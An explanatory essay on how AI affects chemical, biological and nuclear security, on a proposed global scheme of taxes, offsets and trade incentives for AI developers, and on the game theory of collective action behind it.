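# Global incentive schemes for reducing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI

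## How does AI change chemical, biological and nuclear security?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons can cause mass harm. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons spread disease or natural toxins. Nuclear weapons produce a nuclear explosion, while radiological weapons, or "dirty bombs", only scatter radioactive material. Making any of them takes materials, equipment and expertise. Governments have monitored the materials and equipment for decades. Expertise is harder to monitor, and much of the protection has come from how few people have it.

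Artificial intelligence (AI) could make expertise less scarce. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, can explain specialist science to almost anyone. Private companies build most of the strongest models. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that traditional arms control cannot deal with this on its own. They want governments to borrow from climate policy and set up a global scheme of taxes, credits and trade benefits that would charge AI developers for the danger their products create and reward them for reducing it.

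### The existing rules

Most international law on these weapons comes from three treaties and one UN Security Council decision. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and the five that had tested one before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise through safeguards, a system of material accounts, cameras and inspections that should reveal any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

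States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention agree not to make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. The Arms Control Association counts 193 members in *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*; Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague collects declarations from members and inspects relevant sites, including private chemical plants.

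The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. It has about 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, but has never had an inspectorate or a formal way to verify compliance. Even so, CBW Events, which follows the treaty's meetings, notes that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared.

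The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 (2004) binds every state, whatever treaties it has joined. Each state must outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must guard sensitive materials and control their export. The Council defined a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which includes terrorist groups, smugglers and companies. None of these four texts bans radiological weapons by name.

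### What AI offers an attacker

AI could matter most to small groups, which usually lack the experts that a government with a weapons laboratory already employs. Analysts use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, even if its answer looks alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes studies that try to measure uplift by comparing how well people do a task with an AI system and with, for example, internet access alone.

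The most familiar way AI affects security is by finding and explaining knowledge. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, examined its GPT-4 model in 2023, one key risk it named was that the model could produce public but hard-to-find information in a form non-experts can follow. Pan and Cheng cite this finding, but it concerns an old model. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that AI also helps users plan around technical and regulatory obstacles and troubleshoot experiments. Some of this help is practical know-how that scientists normally learn only in the lab.

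Some AI tools learn from biological or chemical data instead of text. Scientists use them to design new proteins, predict how a molecule will behave or work out how to make it. Medical researchers need these abilities, but someone could also use them to cause harm. General-purpose models can now operate many of these tools, so users may need less training than before.

The OPCW's scientific advisers came to a similar view of chemistry in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They paid particular attention to automated laboratories, some of which can be controlled remotely. If an experiment no longer needs a skilled chemist in the room, some of the signs inspectors use to recognise suspicious work may change or disappear.

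An attacker might also cause harm without a weapon. Pan and Cheng warn that hackers could use AI to attack nuclear facilities and their suppliers. They add that forged messages could lead one nuclear-armed state to misread another's intentions, and that false reports could worsen a real emergency by confusing the public.

Experts dispute how much AI adds to the danger. Some think most novices would still fail to get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. But Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

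The risk also depends heavily on how a developer releases a model. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that it uses to turn a question into an answer. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers, so every request passes through a system they control. They can filter requests and answers, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards and work offline, where nobody sees what they ask, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

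Pan and Cheng see this as the turning point. Writing soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and powerful open-weight model, they concluded that the detection of misuse had "gone out the window". That is too strong for AI as a whole, because many people still use models that companies host and monitor, but it is about right for anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can study the models and find their flaws, and people in poorer countries can adapt them without paying for training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones. If that holds, an ability that a company puts behind filters today may be available without them within about a year. Specialised biological tools have even less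 protection. Most are open-weight, and one survey of 375 found that only 3% had any safeguards.

### What AI offers defenders

Inspectors, customs officers and public health agencies have to find a few important signals among many ordinary ones, and AI is good at this. The IAEA thinks software that reviews surveillance footage from nuclear facilities could detect misuse sooner. Two American laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Sandia, have been developing a model that looks for anomalies in the operating data of reprocessing plants, which separate usable material from spent nuclear fuel. The model would alert IAEA inspectors to anomalies that could mean material is being diverted.

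AI could also help with export control, where officials and companies must check whether an item is on a control list and verify the buyer's identity. Pan and Cheng suggest that language models could flag controlled goods, investigate buyers and search far more transaction records than people can read. Toshiba already uses machine learning to match customers' names against export control lists.

The OPCW's scientific advisers recommend a system that would digitise and translate members' declarations and make them searchable, with a human expert approving each record. Software could then look for inconsistencies between declarations. The advisers also want the organisation to use AI to anticipate new chemical threats, using the same design tools that attackers could use. In biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and AI may speed up outbreak detection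 and vaccine development.

It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Bengio and colleagues note, in their discussion of cyberattacks, that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to show that the tools are reliable. Attackers, by contrast, can try any tool available and tolerate failures. Nuclear inspectorates probably face the same problem as these defenders, because they cannot accuse a state of cheating based on the output of software that nobody has validated. Inspectorates also need staff, and the OPCW's advisers urge it to hire data scientists and software engineers.

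### Duties on states, development by firms

All four instruments place their duties on states, while most of the AI comes from private firms. The law can still reach companies. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, requires each member to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the member itself to do. The OPCW explains that its verification covers private chemical enterprises as well as government facilities. The convention therefore shows that governments can write a treaty that sends international inspectors into private businesses.

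States have written nothing comparable for AI. They must prohibit acts such as making, acquiring or transferring a weapon, or assisting someone who does. On any ordinary reading, a company that trains a general-purpose model does none of these things, even if a stranger later uses the model to do great harm.

The export controls in Resolution 1540 come closer, because they extend to technology that could help in designing or producing a weapon. But they apply only where a treaty or arrangement already covers that technology or a state has put it on a national control list. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Security Council committee that oversees the resolution does not require states to adopt any particular list, and does not investigate or prosecute violations. So a state may list certain AI models, but the resolution does not oblige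 it to. Pan and Cheng ask governments to affirm that the resolution extends to the risks from AI, which suggests that not everyone reads it that way.

The IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models. Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the OPCW likewise cannot compel a company to hand over its safety tests or to consult the organisation before releasing a new model. The OPCW's own advisers recommend the modest steps of keeping a list of vendors of AI chemistry tools and trying to make them aware of the risks.

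AI companies set most of their own rules. In 2025 several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released new systems with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the systems would help novices build biological weapons. California and the European Union now require leading developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and New York will do so from 2027. Sofi points out, however, that none of these laws deals specifically with tests for weapons-related abilities.

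A company can also take back a voluntary promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### Who pays for safety and who benefits

Kaplan's explanation describes an old problem in economics. Suppose ten households share a front door, and one owner rents her flat to holidaymakers who keep leaving the door open. The owner and her guests are content with the rent, but the neighbours, who had no part in the deal, now face a higher risk of burglary. That risk is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price doesn't reflect it.

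A stronger lock on a door shared by ten households would be a public good because it would protect every household, including any that refused to pay, and protecting one would not reduce the protection of the others. Say the lock costs €300 and is worth €100 to each household. Together they would gain €1,000, so they should buy it. But a household that bought it alone would spend €300 for a €100 benefit. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, and if they all wait, nobody buys the lock. Enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding.

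An AI developer is in much the same position as the single household. Testing a model thoroughly, filtering its answers or delaying its release costs the company money and may lose it customers. The benefit is a lower chance of an attack, which helps people everywhere, including the company's rivals. The company gets only part of that benefit, through a protected reputation and safer staff. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety because companies bear the costs but cannot capture all of the benefit. Competition can reduce a careful company's share further, because if an attacker can switch to a less careful rival's model, the company's precautions make hardly anyone safer.

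Governments face the same problem, because a state that regulates strictly may slow down its own industry while much of the protection goes to people abroad. Some states could still find it worth acting alone, just as a household that owned four of the ten flats would gain €400 from a €300 lock. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that great powers are in this position with AI, but warn that powers acting separately may push each other into a race. They see another difficulty in sharing safety research, since some of it also makes AI more capable and may give a rival something of military value.

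The same shortfall affects defensive tools. A company that built a better anomaly detector for nuclear inspectors would protect people in every country but could charge very few of them. Pan and Cheng think the technology for such tools already exists, but that there is no reward for turning it into something inspectors can use. They call this contribution "underpriced", and their scheme would put a price on both the contribution and the danger.

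## What would the proposed incentive scheme do?

Pan and Cheng published their proposal in April 2025, when Pan was a research associate at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Cheng was a master's student in the same field. Their article doesn't include tax rates or a draft treaty, but it is detailed enough to work through.

### Why they turn to economics

The argument for the scheme starts from cost. Its proponents write that before DeepSeek, people assumed only billion-dollar companies with vast computing hardware could train and run a leading model. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was cheap to train and could run on a user's own machines. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built on. Rival models probably cost tens of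 millions. Users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, have downloaded R1 more than 10 million times.

Arms control works by monitoring things that are hard to copy or hide. An IAEA inspector can compare the uranium in a store with the amount a state has declared. An AI model is a file, so inspectors have nothing comparable to count. Pan and Cheng therefore want to add economic tools to the existing controls.

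Their second argument does not depend on DeepSeek. They think economic incentives suit the private firms that lead AI development, and they doubt that diplomats could agree on much else. The main forums on nuclear weapons are deadlocked or need consensus, few of the diplomats who attend them have technical knowledge of AI, and their discussions of it have mostly concerned military uses.

Later evidence on cost mostly supports them. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

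Developers of closed models, by contrast, can detect some misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said it had banned the accounts. It could see the misuse partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

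The argument about cost can also lead to a different conclusion. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models how the cost of reproducing a new AI ability falls after a company demonstrates it. As the cost falls, more actors can afford the ability, and controls weaken even if no government relaxes them. Sytsma advises governments to use the remaining time to guard the other inputs an attacker needs to turn the ability into harm, because those may stay scarce after the models have spread. Pan and Cheng would also spend money on such defences, but they rely mainly on the price of the model itself.

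### The four instruments

The first instrument is a global tax on AI developers and consumers. The tax on each product would depend on how much an evaluation found it could contribute to CBRN risks. This is a corrective tax, which a government sets to equal the harm an activity does to others. Under a carbon tax, for example, a factory that pays for each tonne of carbon dioxide will cut its emissions wherever cutting costs less than paying. Pan and Cheng expect AI developers to respond similarly, by building in safeguards or restricting public access to their most dangerous models.

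The tax is proposed partly because it lets the developer, who knows the model best, choose the safeguard. This would narrow the gap in expertise between companies and regulators but not close it, because someone outside the company would still have to evaluate the product before the tax could be calculated.

The proposal also mentions cap-and-trade, in which a government limits total emissions, issues permits up to that limit and lets firms trade them. An AI version would need a unit of weapons risk that companies could buy and sell, and it is far from clear that anyone can measure the risk that precisely.

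Pan and Cheng think a moderate tax would not hold back useful AI, because DeepSeek's methods had cut the cost of language models by as much as 96%. But competition tends to push prices down as costs fall, so a developer may not have the savings left to pay the tax.

The second instrument is offsets. In climate policy, a company that pays for a new forest can earn a certificate for the carbon the trees absorb and sell it to a company that pollutes. An AI developer would similarly earn credit by giving money or tools to counterproliferation, the work of stopping the spread of these weapons. It could fund research and teaching on the subject, or build software that helps inspectors and customs officers. The developer could also use the credit to offset risks it could not remove from its own product.

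For the third instrument, Pan and Cheng borrow from the economist William Nordhaus, who argued in 2015 that modest trade penalties on outsiders could hold together a group of countries that cut their emissions. Governments would identify a club of responsible AI innovators and give its members tax credits and free trade in semiconductors, the chips that AI runs on. Chips are an attractive reward because developers need many of them.

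The fourth is a set of penalties for those who neglect the risk, with moderate export controls on companies and other organisations and tariffs on countries. Export controls on chips already exist, and their record is mixed. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on a type of Nvidia chip that the United States barred from sale to China in 2023. In Sytsma's model, too, such controls delay the spread of an ability but may not stop it permanently.

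It isn't clear whether the club's members would be countries, as Nordhaus had in mind, or companies, as the word "innovators" suggests. This would matter to a careful company in a careless country, which might qualify for cheap chips as a member and then face a tariff because of its government.

### An invented tax bill

The article gives no numerical example, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an assessor scores every AI product from 0 to 100 for its potential contribution to CBRN risks, and the tax is €1 million a year for each point. A company offers a chatbot that is good at biology and runs on the company's own computers. The chatbot scores 40, so the company owes €40 million a year.

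The company then adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens and starts checking the identity of users who want advanced laboratory help. These safeguards cost €6 million a year. The assessor retests the product and lowers its score to 25, which cuts the tax by €15 million. Next, the company spends €4 million on a tool that helps nuclear inspectors find anomalies, and the assessor grants an offset worth €10 million.

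| | Risk score | Tax due | Spending on safeguards and offset | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 40 | €40 million | €0 | €40 million |
| Safeguards | 25 | €25 million | €6 million | €31 million |
| Safeguards and offset | 25 | €15 million | €10 million | €25 million |

Each step saves the company money, so it has a reason to take both. But if the safeguards had cost €20 million, it would have been cheaper to pay the full tax and leave the chatbot as it was. That would be the right outcome if €1 million a point matched the harm, but a bad one if the rate was too low.

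The offset reduces the company's bill but leaves the chatbot's score unchanged, because the chatbot is still as useful to a would-be poisoner as before the company helped the inspectors. The public benefits only if the new tool removes at least as much danger somewhere else.

If the company publishes the model's weights instead, people who download them bypass the filter and the identity checks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that such measures depend on the developer controlling the connection between user and model. An assessor should therefore refuse the 15-point reduction. The framework moves much of the work of reducing risk to the early stages of training. For example, a developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data, which could earn a lower score if the model still lacked that knowledge after other people modified it.

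A tax like this would fall hardest on open release and would meet opposition. CBS News reports that in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. A tax would still allow open release, but a company that gives its model away has no sales from which to pay a large tax.

### Where the money would go, and who would act

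Pan and Cheng suggest spending the revenue on the extra national and international monitoring and counterproliferation that governments would need to keep the public as safe as before. To guarantee this, each government would probably have to write it into law. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that revenue can otherwise go to unrelated spending.

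No international body can currently send AI companies a tax bill. The proposal is for a multilateral framework with national legislation behind it, which presumably means that governments would agree on common rules and each would collect its own share. Pan and Cheng name several steps towards that:

- Governments would affirm that Resolution 1540 covers AI risks, both inside and outside the committee that oversees it.
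- The UN General Assembly would set up a group of governmental experts. It would define the costs and benefits of AI for CBRN security, consider how to evaluate models, and study whether pricing and offsets are feasible.
- The 2026 Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would urge states to report on their progress in introducing incentive schemes. It would also give richer and poorer countries a place to discuss how to balance controls with fair access to AI.
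- The IAEA and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests would consider setting up scientific advisory boards on AI, and governments would offer tax credits to companies that help such bodies with their monitoring.

Most of these steps are requests to study, affirm or report. They also depend on some of the same forums that Pan and Cheng describe as deadlocked, so the scheme is politically harder than it looks from the list.

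### What the proposal leaves open

Pan and Cheng admit that climate policy has its own implementation problems and that not all of its tools would transfer immediately. They concede that nobody fully understands how AI affects CBRN security, and that the effects may be impossible to measure exactly. They want the expert group to give particular attention to how controls would affect developing countries. In their view, the basic case for putting a price on the risk still holds.

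They describe the rate only as "moderate". By the logic of a corrective tax, the rate should depend on the harm, so a small chance of mass death could justify a very high rate. But Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of AI catastrophes "inherently speculative", so in practice governments would set the rate more by negotiation than by calculation.

The tax base, which is what a government measures and charges for, is also vague. A charge per product would be the same for a university project with 50 users as for a chatbot with a billion, if their scores were equal. A charge per user would fix that, but nobody can count the users of a downloaded model. It is also unclear what the score should compare a model with. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach based on "marginal risk", the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.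 Under that approach, the first company to publish a model with a dangerous ability would owe a lot, while a company that published an equivalent model a month later might owe almost nothing.

The proposal does not name an assessor either. The OPCW lacks the power to do this work, and much of the relevant expertise is moving to the firms that would owe the tax. Sofi reports that Anthropic advertised for a specialist to design tests of what Claude can do with chemical weapons and explosives, and asked for at least five years of experience in defence against them. An international assessor would have to compete for the same people. Pan and Cheng leave monitoring compliance to the expert group, and set no penalty for a company that hides a bad test result.

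### Who could be made to pay?

A tax requires an identifiable taxpayer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that powerful models are now beyond control. If someone runs a downloaded model at home undetected, nobody can tax them as a consumer.

The original developer is easier to find. DeepSeek released R1 under its own name and has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so the Chinese government could tax it if it wanted to. A charge due on release would give even an open-weight developer a reason to test its model first. The charge would not affect copies of older models that people already have.

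Other people can then change the model. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that fine-tunes an existing model, training it further for a particular purpose, should count as a developer. If it doesn't, one company could publish a fairly harmless model and leave another to add the dangerous abilities without being taxed. But counting such firms as developers would require the tax authority to find everyone who fine-tunes, including terrorist groups, which are unlikely to report what they have done.

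The more accurate the premise is, the fewer dangerous developers the tax will reach, because small groups that train powerful models in secret will not pay it. If a few known companies still do most of the important training, the tax could work, but governments could also inspect or license those companies directly. The case for a tax then depends on Pan and Cheng's other argument, that private firms respond better to prices than to controls designed for states.

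## Why do states hold back, and when can incentives change that?

Companies would owe nothing under the scheme until governments passed it into law. Each government has the same reason to wait as the households with the shared front door, a situation economists call a collective action problem.

### Five states and one law

Suppose five similar states are each considering a law that makes AI companies test their models for weapons-related abilities. A state that passes the law loses 10, because its companies lose time and customers. The law also makes an attack slightly less likely everywhere, which is worth 3 to each of the five states. Each law therefore brings a total benefit of 15 and a loss of 10.

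| Other states that pass the law | Result for a state that passes it | Result for a state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 |

If all five pass the law, each receives 15, pays 10 and is left with 5. But a state that stays out while the other four act gets 12. Whatever the others do, staying out leaves a state 7 better off, because it saves 10 and gives up only the 3 it would have gained from its own law. If all five governments reason this way, none passes the law and each gets 0. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

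An incentive has to exceed that gap of 7. If the other four states act, a reward of 8 for passing the law would give a state 13, compared with 12 for staying out. A penalty of 8 would reduce the 12 to 4, which is less than the 5 the state would get by passing the law. A reward or penalty of 6 would be too small to change the state's choice. Real states differ, so a smaller incentive could still persuade a government that finds the law less burdensome or feels especially exposed to an attack. The "moderate" taxes and tariffs that Pan and Cheng propose might work this way, persuading only states that were already nearly willing.

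### Who pays for the reward?

Rewards of 8 for five states come to 40, while the five laws together produce a net gain of only 25. The states could still afford this if each paid 8 into a fund and got 8 back. But if payment is voluntary, a state can pass the law, collect its reward and leave the others to fill the fund, so states free-ride on the fund instead of on each other's laws. One state would not pay another directly either, because it gains only 3 from a neighbour's law. Three states would gain 9 between them and could share the cost of the reward, but each would prefer the other two to pay.

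The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published an analysis of the same difficulty in nature conservation. Rich countries wanted poorer ones to protect more species and were ready to compensate them, but each rich country also benefited from what the others paid. In the simplest version of its model, no agreement to share the payments was stable, even among only a few countries.

A penalty is cheaper if it works, because nobody has to pay anything when every state passes the law for fear of losing 8. But the threat has to be believable, and carrying it out usually hurts the states that made it, for example through lost trade.

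A deposit combines the two. In *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, countries that join a climate treaty receive refunds that reward them for cutting emissions. In the five-state example, each member might deposit 8 at the start and get it back only after passing the law. A member that broke its promise would end up with 4 instead of 5, and the money for the rewards would already have been collected. But a state that never joined would lose no deposit, and would still get 12 if the other four acted.

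Governments could also promise to match each other's efforts. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* warns that if countries can go back on their promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and everyone returns to the emissions they would have chosen anyway.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No authority can reliably make a state honour a treaty the way a court can make a company honour a contract. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means each member prefers to stay in and no outsider prefers to join. The economist Scott Barrett worked out how large such treaties can be.

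In the five-state example, suppose the states that sign a treaty act as a bloc and pass the law only if the bloc gains from it. With three members, each law brings the bloc 9 and costs 10, so none of them passes it. With four, each law brings the bloc 12, so they all pass it. Each member then gets 2 and the outsider gets 12. No member leaves, because the other three would repeal their laws and everyone would get 0. The outsider doesn't join, because it would get 5 instead of 12. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give the general rule from a later version of Barrett's model, which is that the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of acting divided by one country's benefit. In this example, 10 divided by 3 is about 3.3, so four states sign.

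When four of the five states sign, the group gets 20 of a possible 25. But the number that sign doesn't grow with the number of states. With 100 states and the same costs and benefits, four would still sign, and the world would get 1,160 of a possible 29,000.

The model in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) lets countries choose how much to do as well as whether to join, and it gives a similar result. In FAO's worked example of the model, ten identical countries gain 38,000 in total without a treaty and would gain 200,000 with full cooperation. The self-enforcing treaty has three members and raises the total to 57,200. Each member gains 4,600 and each outsider gains 6,200. A fourth country stays out because joining would reduce its gain from 6,200 to 5,600.

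The three stay together because members do more when another country joins and less when one leaves. Members would carry out the threat to do less because it suits them, but the threat is weak when there are many members, since one country's departure then changes the others' plans very little. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies the same reasoning to infectious disease.

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they could also threaten to end cooperation permanently if any of them cheats. In the five-state example, a government that cheats gains 7 this year and loses 5 in every later year. That should deter any government that values next year's results at more than about 58% of this year's. But once a government has cheated, everyone would be better off forgiving it than carrying out the threat, and a government that expects forgiveness has less to fear. Barrett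 also studied agreements that can survive the temptation to forgive and found that they, too, achieve little when many countries are involved.

His results suggest that a small group of countries may be able to gain a great deal from a treaty, while one that nearly every country signs probably requires little more than they would have done anyway. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which involved four countries, as a success. This is fairly good news for AI because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, a few countries that lead AI development would make most of the key decisions. If dangerous models came only from those countries, a small treaty could reduce much of the risk. It would become less effective as companies elsewhere learned to build similar models.

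### When one state can spoil or save everything

We have assumed so far that each law adds the same amount of safety, so the result depends on the states' total effort. Other public goods depend on whoever does least or whoever does most. Hirshleifer (1983) compared all three kinds in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, and Barrett later built his book *Why Cooperate?* around similar distinctions.

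Suppose the five laws protect people only if every state passes one, in which case each state receives 15. A state that trusts the other four to pass theirs gets 5 by joining them and 0 by staying out, so it needs no reward. But it must be sure of them, because it loses 10 if it passes its law and any other state does not. Hirshleifer showed that goods like this, which depend on the weakest contribution, suffer much less from free-riding than goods that depend on total effort.

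Free-riding is worse when only the best effort counts. Suppose software that detects theft from nuclear plants costs 10 to develop and is worth 3 to each of the five states, and a second version would add nothing. Every state hopes another will develop it. But an incentive scheme would have to reward only one developer, and a little over 7 would be enough, compared with more than 35 when all five states must act.

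*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) describes laboratory tests of all three cases. The volunteers behaved much as the theory predicts when they took turns, and still made some progress towards the best result when they chose at the same time.

Safeguards on AI models are close to a weakest-link good, because an attacker can switch to the least careful company's model. The comparison isn't exact, since a less capable model poses little danger even without filters.

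Pathogen security is more mixed. A thief will look for the most careless laboratory, and an attacker who wants synthetic DNA will look for a seller that doesn't screen orders. Preventing accidents depends more on total effort, since each laboratory that improves its procedures makes an outbreak less likely. Defensive software is mostly a best-effort good because everyone can copy a good program, although each country still has to install it and train people to use it.

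An incentive scheme should therefore treat these goods differently. A prize or grant for one excellent developer suits defensive software, but for safeguards and pathogen security the money may have to go to whoever does least. Suppose one of the five states valued full protection at only 5, perhaps because it did not expect to be a target. It would stay out even if it trusted the others, and each of them would miss a gain of 5. Together they could easily afford to pay it slightly more than 5 to join, but paying it would give the other states a reason to appear reluctant too.

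### Companies in a race

Companies face a similar choice among themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, lists five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. It helps if companies trust each other, gain a lot if all of them cooperate and lose a lot if none do. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful when a rival is not, and gains little by cheating. The gain from cheating depends on how valuable it is to be first, and Askell and colleagues note that in some markets latecomers do better than pioneers.

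*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race mathematically, and *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds rewards and penalties. In each round, two teams choose between safe and unsafe work. Safe work costs *c* and moves a team forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The teams share a small income, *b*, every round, and the winner takes a large prize, *B*, or splits it after a tie. A team that finishes first by working unsafely loses everything with probability *p*. Over time, teams copy whichever approach earns more.

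Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work (*s* = 1.5). Two unsafe teams then finish in two-thirds of the time, which is worth it to them as a group if their chance of keeping their winnings is above two-thirds. Safe work is better for the group once *p*, the chance of losing the winnings, is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. But an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so unsafe work continues to spread until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%.

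| Risk that an unsafe winner loses everything | Better for the teams as a group | What most teams end up doing | Effect of penalties | Effect of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Can hold back useful progress | No harm |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work | Usually help | Help if they are efficient |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | No harm | No harm |

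Incentives are needed only in the middle range. There, a careful team can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speed up another careful team by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the team that takes it. Strong penalties reduced unsafe work even when they slowed the punisher as much as the rival. Rewards helped only when they sped up the recipient more than they slowed the giver, and they worked better than penalties only when they were also large. Teams that gave rewards always did worse than careful teams that accepted help and gave none, so reward-givers remained rare, which is the same problem as the fund that nobody wants to pay into.

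When the risk was below 33%, very efficient penalties backfired because they stopped fast work that would have left the teams better off. Han and colleagues therefore think rewards are safer while the risk is unknown. If it becomes clear early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft and medicines, they think penalties may work better.

That advice needs changing for weapons risks, because the model assumes that a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. If someone uses a chatbot to make a poison, most of the victims have no connection with the chatbot company. If a disaster also caused outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the same arithmetic would make safe work better for everyone taken together once the risk passed about 3%, rather than 33%. Many penalties that look excessive in the model would then be justified. The model also assumes that the rewards and penalties come from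 rival teams, not from a government that can tax them all.

### Does fear of disaster make people cooperate?

Perhaps states would need less incentive if they were frightened enough. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this idea in 2008 with groups of six students. Each student received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If not, they risked losing it all.

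Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%. A student who paid a fair share kept €20 if the group succeeded. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So half the groups failed at 90% risk, even though students would clearly have kept more if they had each paid a fair share.

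The students in that experiment knew exactly how much they had to collect. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined what happens when people don't know. It put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

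When the students knew the target, 18 of 20 groups reached it, including all ten groups that did not know exactly how much they would lose if they failed. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. In another 20 groups, a spinning wheel set the target between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. Sixteen of these groups bought fewer than 100, so they could not have reached any target, and the other four fell short of the target the wheel set. These 20 groups bought an average of just under 80 chips, although they had proposed higher targets than the groups that knew how many they needed.

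The prices explain the difference. With a known target of 150, a student who bought a fair share of 15 chips spent €6 to avoid losing €15. With an unknown target, each chip above 100 reduced the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Counting the five-cent payment, that was worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group, but the chip cost €1, so uncertainty turned the game back into a prisoners' dilemma. It also made students less likely to keep their promises. When the target was known, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was unknown, at least three-quarters bought fewer.

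In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. No group avoided disaster when the target was known only to lie between 140 and 160, but four in ten did when the range was 145 to 155.

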